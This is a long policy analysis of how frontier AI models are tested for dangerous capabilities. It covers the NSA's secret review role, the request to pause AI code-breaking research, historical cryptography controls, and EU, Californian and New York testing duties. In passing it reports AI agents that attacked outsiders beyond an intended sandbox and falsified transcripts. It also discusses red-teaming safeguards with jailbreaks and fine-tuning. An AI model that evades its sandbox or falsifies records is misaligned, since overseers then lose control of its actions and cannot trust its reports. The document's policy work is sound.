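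No official document confirms this report, and VandeHei doesn't name the models or say why they were held back. Some of the "several" may be cases already known, such as the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June and the limited release of GPT-5.6, in which case the report adds less than it appears to. If there are others, the United States has had something like compulsory approval for frontier models while disclaiming it in published policy.

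There are reasons to support the government's handling of the matter, as VandeHei does. The NSA has tools and knowledge of foreign hackers that it can't show to a company, and thieves would learn which weights to steal from a public announcement that a model is too dangerous to release. But a secret veto has no published standard. A company that thinks the NSA has made a technical mistake can't ask outside experts to check, and outsiders can't tell whether a model was held back for its hacking ability or because its maker had annoyed the White House.

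Axios also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models in tests. That is too sweeping for nuclear questions, which NNSA has tested, but it may well be right for hacking. If so, an American rule confining cyber elicitation to government would in practice confine it to the NSA, which has a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. The June order partly guards against this with a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where the NSA, CISA and companies check software flaws and coordinate repairs. But companies take part voluntarily, and the order doesn't expressly require the NSA to hand over every flaw it finds while testing a model.

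Political control of this work has also moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice. The president can dismiss at will both Clayton and the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI. Elected control is part of what people want from a public institution, but it may leave a tester that is independent of companies dependent on a president who favours some of them.

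### A Chinese model

On 23 July 2026 the two civilian institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). They tested Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. That is a narrower skill than breaking into a network like Zero Energy, where the model also has to find the way in.

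The assessment is a good example of what public testers can do together, but neither government had any say in how Moonshot AI built or tested Kimi K3. A British or American ban on private elicitation would not apply to a laboratory in Beijing, and a Chinese developer has little reason to offer its unreleased models to the NSA. American officials can restrict the use of a Chinese model in the United States, but such restrictions don't stop people elsewhere from eliciting its most dangerous capabilities.

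The government testers have the freest access to open-weight models made by companies over which their governments have the least power. Z.ai, another Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI can therefore retrain GLM-5.3 without anyone's consent, whereas it needs OpenAI's consent to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off.

A government-only rule would prohibit a university in Ohio from testing how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, but it would not stop a criminal group abroad from doing so. The rule would still keep some hazardous transcripts and altered models from accumulating in the United States, but fewer people would be warning American hospitals and banks about upcoming threats.

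### Could they take over the work?

Whether government testers could handle the work depends on how much of it they were given. Suppose that each of the five companies with CAISI agreements produced four covered models a year, and that each model got the full 30 days of government review. The 20 reviews would take 600 days in total, so on average between one and two models would be under review at any time. A well-staffed agency could manage that, though the models would probably arrive in clusters.

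Companies, however, also elicit dangerous capabilities during training and whenever they change a classifier. AISI, CAISI and the NSA's framework were not designed to meet those daily needs. A state that took over all elicitation would have to put testers inside every company or make companies queue for each experiment.

Public bodies have knowledge that companies lack. The National Cyber Security Centre knows a good deal about how real attackers behave, and it helped AISI design ranges that reflect this. NNSA did much the same for nuclear questions. But in both cases the state shared its knowledge without forbidding anyone else to test. The benefit comes from the state's participation, and it is hard to find an example here where excluding companies would have increased it.

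Pay also makes recruitment hard, because people who can do this work well can earn far more at the companies. To help, the June order expands a federal hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists. If only the state offered jobs in elicitation, some of the companies' testers would move to it, but others would take different jobs in AI, which are plentiful.

### Proposals to make government tests compulsory

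Of the testers' weaknesses, their reliance on companies' consent is the one that legislation could most easily fix. In November 2024, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. By the end of 2025, the government had not introduced a bill.

In the United States, the most direct proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing one without that testing. Congress has not passed the bill.

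The Congressional Research Service points to two others. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations before some systems go into use, but it is mainly about discrimination by algorithms and would do little about weapons. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would cover security testing of frontier models. In July it was still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

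The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government the right to test models even if a company refuses to cooperate. Developers and others could still run their own tests, and developers could still repair their own safeguards. But the government could keep its results to itself, so compulsory testing would need to come with a duty for the government to publish at least whether each model passed and who decided.

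## The NSA's request to pause AI code-breaking research

In the autumn of 2026 the US National Security Agency asked several AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. The companies reportedly agreed, though no known law required them to. The NSA has its own code-breakers, and nobody has suggested that they stopped too, so this episode has come closer than any other to confining a field of elicitation to the state.

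Code-breaking research can uncover flaws that take much longer to fix than those exploited in the hacking tests at OpenAI and AISI. An agent that breaks into a network usually exploits a fault in a particular program, which its maker can often repair within days. A weakness in the mathematics of a common encryption method affects every program that uses it, and replacing the method everywhere takes years.

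### What the models found

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove where a message or program came from. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's public-key encryption if anyone built one large enough. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years.

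The attack took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in usage costs, and it effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 makes a scheme about 18 billion billion times easier to break. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Since HAWK had not been deployed, no one had to replace it.

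On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Several of the new American "post-quantum" standards are based on it. According to The Record, three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption faster.

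The attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems now in use, according to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor, won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

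The findings that worried the government are different and still secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company, independently of the other, had discovered flaws in encryption methods that the internet relies on, while testing models it had not released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, not in any one program, and leave the post-quantum standards unaffected. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

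This left outsiders to guess, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of the guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might let ordinary computers attack a common family of 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are still impractical. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been at a briefing, advised people to assume that the discovery affected both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method. The Financial Times, however, reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a version common in online finance.

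### How the pause came about

The companies had been talking to the government since the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken any encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the research.

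Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all paused this research at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Its two anonymous sources said that Google's work came to a near standstill in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) also dates OpenAI's pause to November. But it places the order to halt in the week of the NSA's public warning, which is hard to reconcile with the companies stopping a month or two earlier at the agency's request.

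VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, so some research may have continued under supervision. Anthropic published its lattice papers more than a month after its pause reportedly began. It may have finished the work earlier, or the request may not have covered it.

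A request from the NSA is probably hard to refuse. In June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so the company knew what officials could do if they were unhappy.

The discoveries became public on 2 December, when the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA jointly announced that American companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight large technology companies backed the call. Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than a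 fifth of its value, according to Wheatley.

### Three proposed rules

The NSA is now considering something more lasting than a request. Reuters' sources described three possible rules, which the agency has shared with AI companies:

1. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
2. The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI code-breaking.
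3. Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The reports published on 7 December added objections but no draft text or legal basis.

The clearance rule looks the hardest to impose. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* that the government often demands clearances from contractors but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Nuclear weapons data is secret by law no matter who produces it, but cryptography has no equivalent statute. Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A proof that Anthropic's staff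 worked out on Anthropic's computers doesn't obviously qualify.

The government could get around this by contracting with the companies or using the Commerce Department's export controls. But a company can decline a contract, and export rules have long exempted most published research. A ban on publishing mathematics would also face the constitutional objections that *The Progressive* raised in 1979, and the government would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to support its case.

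The effect of giving the NSA a first look depends largely on what the agency could do afterwards. Two weeks to comment before a company told the affected software makers would add little to what Anthropic already did with its lattice papers. But if the agency could keep a finding secret for as long as it liked, it would in effect have a veto over disclosure. Nobody outside the talks seems to know which version the NSA has in mind.

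Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun on the third proposal. They said they were strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to stop them helping to develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography". Under that wording, the models could still help attack a scheme like HAWK, which nobody used. A much broader limit, on finding weaknesses in any algorithm, would stop designers from testing their own new schemes by attacking them.

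All three proposals describe code-breaking done inside companies under state supervision, rather than only by government staff, so they are looser than the pause. But if the pause became permanent, the NSA would be the main American organisation still doing this research with advanced AI, or would at least have a say in everyone else's.

### What could a delay buy?

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. The fear is reasonable because a written attack on a common algorithm may run to only a few pages, so a thief could take it far more easily than a model's weights, and the company might never notice. A company avoids this risk if it never discovers such an attack.

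A model's weights still exist during a pause, though, and could be stolen. Finding the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, which is trivial for a state, so a thief who took a sufficiently capable model could probably repeat its discoveries. A pause therefore keeps new attacks undiscovered only while the company keeps the model secure. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models, and that may matter more than the pause.

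Defenders also need time. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to adopt post-quantum methods for key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to adopt them for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to switch their own systems to these methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

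Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, devised a simple test of whether a plan like this is fast enough. Let *x* be the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, it is already too late to protect some of the information. Suppose a hospital will finish replacing its encryption in 2031 and must keep its records private for 20 years. The old encryption must then remain unbroken until 2051, because an attacker could copy the last records sent under it and decrypt them later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted material for this purpose.

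By this test, every month that nobody can break the old encryption helps, because old secrets gradually lose their value. But a two-month delay pushes *z* back by at most two months, and only for attackers who depend on the American companies' discoveries.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports government control of this research. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it, and said officials were right to decide how companies do the work and who sees the results. His support is notable because the restrictions would bind his own company, but it is weaker evidence that they are wise, because OpenAI needs the government's goodwill to release its models. The day before the podcast, OpenAI had also signed a statement that cited Goldwasser's warning against slowing legitimate research. The two positions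 are compatible, since someone can think the government should decide and still hope it lets the research continue.

### A monopoly over mathematics

Goldwasser supports caution in publishing discoveries and welcomes closer work between AI companies, intelligence agencies and academic cryptographers. But she objects to slowing discovery itself, because people trust an encryption method only after many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If fewer people try, the method becomes less trustworthy without becoming any stronger. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

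Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells tools for computing on encrypted data. Most such tools rely on structured lattices, so she has a commercial reason to calm fears about Anthropic's attack. But she also argues that people should look for more attacks, and it is harder to see a commercial reason for that.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not. Another of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers worked on code-breaking throughout, a 60-day pause would have used up two thirds of the lead.

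That subtraction probably exaggerates the loss. American models kept improving in other ways during the pause, so researchers who resume will have better tools than when they stopped. Other estimates of the gap are also longer. The 2026 Singapore Consensus put it at up to 12 months for open-weight models, and the same pause would have used up only a sixth of that lead. But even 12 months is much shorter than the four years or more that agencies have to protect their most important systems. Supporters of a long pause therefore need some reason to think that rivals are further behind in code-breaking than in AI generally, and none has appeared in public.

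Clearances would also exclude some of the people who know the subject best. The ordinary American clearance is open only to citizens, and AI companies employ experts from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it. HAWK's designers worked mostly in Europe, and under a strict clearance rule, an American tester who broke their scheme might not have been allowed to explain the attack to them.

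Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, Castro (2026) similarly argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. This is probably right about weaknesses that defenders can repair in time, but less convincing about one they cannot repair for five years, because until then the finding helps attackers more than defenders.

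Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations to replace their encryption in a hurry, which would be more expensive than a planned replacement and could disable important systems. He understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and would lose access to further information if they spoke. By 4 December, NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published only a short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian found the NSA more informative, although much of his field distrusts it.

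### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

IBM and the NSA did keep one earlier secret of this kind. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Its designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. IBM kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA, which already knew about it. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed that the team had known about it since 1974.

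IBM and the NSA kept a major code-breaking method out of the open literature for about 16 years. DES users benefited, because IBM had designed the cipher to withstand the attack. Designers of other ciphers did not know to do the same, and some of their ciphers turned out to be weak. The NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the DES key, which ended up at 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

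Another secret from the same period lasted only a few years. Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption by 1974, and American academics independently published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. Far fewer people worked on cryptography then than now, and none of them had an AI model that could work on a problem for 60 hours.

At first, the NSA relied mainly on persuasion to restrain academics. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society, warning that presenting cryptography papers at a conference might break arms export law. The researchers presented them anyway. In the early 1980s the agency settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it papers before publication, and it could request changes but not require them. In 1989 it objected to Xerox's plan to publish a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle,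 a Xerox researcher. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

The export controls of the 1990s had legal force but still failed. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export products only with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student using a network of ordinary computers found such a key in eight days. Foreign firms could sell stronger products, American firms complained, and the government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. Some web software kept the weak export mode for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

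The Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper chip in 1993, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. Castro recounts that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way for users to communicate without the government being able to listen in. The chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the data that let officials recover a key, so a user could try up to 65,536 forgeries until one passed. The administration eventually dropped the plan.

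Reuters and Castro both compare the NSA's proposals with the 1990s. The restrictions are similarly severe, but their aims are nearly opposite. The 1990s export rules kept strong encryption away from people, whereas the NSA is now urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption and wants to restrict the search for flaws in the old kind. The DES episode is a closer parallel and gives the NSA's proposals more support, but it also shows how an open-ended secret disadvantages the people who aren't told.

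### EternalBlue, and an agency with two jobs

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. A weakness in common encryption threatens the first job and could help with the second. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA learned of a theft and warned the company. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of hospital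 trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another attack, NotPetya, used the same tool and caused billions of dollars of damage.

Two lessons seem fairly secure. The first is that the NSA can lose its most valuable secrets, and a rule giving it a first look at every company's findings would create another store of secrets that could be stolen. The second is that disclosure alone does not protect people. Microsoft's repair had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and many organisations had not installed it. If the stolen secret had been an attack on a common encryption method, organisations would have needed years to replace that method.

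The agency has also deliberately promoted a weak design. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that it had influenced a NIST standard for generating random numbers, which encryption programs use to make keys, and NIST later withdrew the standard, as Castro recounts. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its firewalls, and researchers found that the intruders had exploited the generator from that standard.

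The government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found. If it did, the pause might partly protect a source of intelligence, and the public has lost years to prepare.

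Some evidence favours the NSA. In January 2020 it reported a serious flaw in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates so that Microsoft could fix it, although it could have kept the flaw for its own use. Its December 2026 warning also points towards defence. An agency that wanted to keep reading other people's messages would be unlikely to urge the world to replace its encryption, though by then several companies knew of the weaknesses and secrecy may no longer have been practical.

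China already has a compulsory first look. Since September 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and the information reaches the country's intelligence service, according to Atlantic Council research. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to an increase in attacks by Chinese state hackers using previously unknown flaws. Americans criticised the rule for this reason, which would be harder to do if the NSA got a similar one. Giving NIST or CISA a first look at the same time as the NSA would make it harder for the NSA to withhold a finding, provided that those agencies had staff able to understand it and permission to object.

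### What defenders gain from company searches

The value of finding a weakness depends heavily on whether anyone can do something about it.

| What the AI found | Was it in use? | What defenders can do | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | No | Choose another scheme | Designers withdrew it within a day |
| Attack on some structured lattices | Related methods are in the new standards | Use larger keys or other lattices if the attack improves | NIST has kept its standards |
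| Undisclosed weaknesses | Yes | Move to post-quantum encryption | Officials and companies are speeding up the move |
| Software flaws in Anthropic's Glasswing project | Yes | Repair each program | 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported |

HAWK is close to an ideal case for allowing this kind of research. For about $100,000, Anthropic may have kept the United States from adopting a weak standard and then spending years replacing it. Nobody had protected anything with HAWK, so there was little for a thief to take. A rule that stopped or classified this work would have made Americans less safe, and it is hard to think of anyone it would have protected.

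Discovering the undisclosed weaknesses helped considerably, because it gave officials a reason to bring forward a change that most organisations had been postponing. But officials needed to know only that the weaknesses existed and roughly how serious they were. Turning them into a practical attack would help defenders much less and thieves a good deal more. A pause on elicitation makes the most sense for this further work, at least until important systems have made the change.

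Anthropic's Glasswing project, which looks for flaws in other people's software, suggests that fixing flaws is sometimes a bigger bottleneck than finding them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted the entries in the project's public ledger. Of the 5,083 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the ledger listed about 4% as fixed. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger didn't record. But volunteers run many of these software projects, and they can't fix flaws as fast as AI can find them.

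An unrepaired flaw that several people know about is more dangerous than one nobody has found. Critics of company testing can reasonably argue that Anthropic should search no faster than flaws are repaired, or pay for more repairs. But confining the searches to the NSA would not help the maintainers, because others could still find the flaws, and the agency's record with EternalBlue suggests that it would report some of them late.

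A rule based on these differences would let companies and universities attack any scheme not yet in use, and require special handling only for practical attacks on encryption that people rely on now. The companies' phrase "widely used cryptography" comes close to this distinction. Judging by what Reuters' sources described, the NSA's proposals do not yet include it.

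## Laws that oblige companies to test their own models

The NSA's proposals would limit what American companies may look for in their own models. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous abilities. California and New York have passed weaker laws that require developers to publish their own plans for assessing such dangers. None of the three laws prohibits a company from eliciting any capability.

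The law rarely requires companies to test their own AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) surveyed jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Most of these governments could therefore confine the elicitation of dangerous capabilities to public institutions without first repealing a duty to test.

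### What European law requires of a developer

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find out how it could cause harm. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025.

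The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on dangerous capabilities, which the lead drafters expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

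Every signatory of the code must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers they are worried about could, and the code lists fine-tuning among the methods. They should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also attack the safeguards, for instance with jailbreaks or further training. For an open-weight model that a capable attacker could retrain, these rules come close to requiring what OpenAI did to gpt-oss.

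The code suggests uplift studies as one of several methods, so a company can choose others. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A company that allowed only 20 business days could not run a trial like Active Site's, whose laboratory sessions alone took a summer.

The code also gives a public institution access to some hazardous material. By the time a model goes on sale, the company must normally have given the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a full account of its tests. This includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for many more. The company may redact passages only where national security law requires it, which could matter for tests of nuclear capabilities or for any cryptography work that the NSA managed to classify.

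Companies must also keep a register of every device and location that holds their unreleased weights, much like a laboratory's inventory of select agents. They are exempt from the code's security rules if anyone can already download a more capable model.

Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. This was arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting, according to interface, a European think tank that supported it against industry opposition. The final text exempts a company if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A government laboratory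 could serve as the outside evaluator if it was independent of the company and had the right expertise and security.

### The Commission's power to run its own tests

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether a company has obeyed the law, if the company's documents don't show this, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to back this power with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is itself an offence.

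Before August, the European Commission had to ask companies for access to their models. In May it was pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, while OpenAI was reportedly offering access to one of its own models, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. AISI and CAISI have no comparable right. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it finds an apparent breach of the Act.

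The Commission can also make a company switch off logs that would record what the Commission's testers do. That keeps the test confidential, but a company would also use logs to notice an agent attacking outsiders. After the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, the Commission would be unwise to use this power without doing its own monitoring.

The Commission still has few staff for this work. When the code came out in July 2025, its lead drafters praised the AI Office's experts but wanted the AI safety unit expanded to 100 people. AISI reported having about that many technical staff that year. Fortune (2026) reported a year later that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but did not say how many of them could test a model.

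In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of weapons and hacking risks. So even the public body with the strongest legal right to test frontier models expects to rely on outsiders. When it appoints experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators, including SecureBio, have had such contracts, which don't automatically disqualify them.

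### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's testing incidents gave the Commission a reason to use its powers. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August.

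Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that its requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal cases could open that month, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip into January. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

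Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission describes the exemption in similar terms on its website.

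The exemption is most likely to cover tests of OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for release. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well if that model was already on sale in Europe, because OpenAI would not have been testing it before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act also applies once a company starts using a model internally, but accepts that the Act does not cover earlier training and experiments.

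The text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, which suggests that what happens during development counts. The Commission's own guidance also links some duties to the development stage, as Lexis+ notes.

A less convincing reply is that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for a planned trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents did act in the real world, but OpenAI had planned to keep them inside a sandbox. The companies can also point out that the attacks happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began.

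If the exemption does apply, European law requires companies to elicit dangerous capabilities but barely regulates how safely they do so before release. That gap seems more serious than the lack of a rule on who may do the testing.

The code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, so it could have met that deadline. But the five days start only at discovery, so a company that took seven months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with one of its own, could still meet the deadline.

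### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

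SB 53 mainly requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they write themselves, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't prescribe any particular test or standard of elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. It also gave companies' frameworks a median score of 18%, with a top score of 34% for Anthropic, and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps. A company can hardly violate a commitment that vague, so the law gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

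Its duty to report incidents is also narrower than the European code's. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. The transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified might qualify, since ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, but the deception would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found no duty to report near misses.

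New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

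Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

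### If companies could not elicit biological uplift

If Congress barred companies from eliciting biological uplift and gave that work to a federal laboratory, the ban would override any conflicting state law. But a company that sold its model in Europe would still have duties under European law.

| Duty | Could the company still meet it? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act: evaluate and attack the model | For hacking, yes; for biology, no | Let an approved public laboratory do the biology tests |
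| EU Act: assess and reduce risks | Partly, with the laboratory's results | Make the laboratory share enough to build safeguards |
| EU Act: report incidents and protect the model | Yes | None |
| EU code: run internal tests and use outside evaluators | Only the outside half | Drop the internal biology tests |
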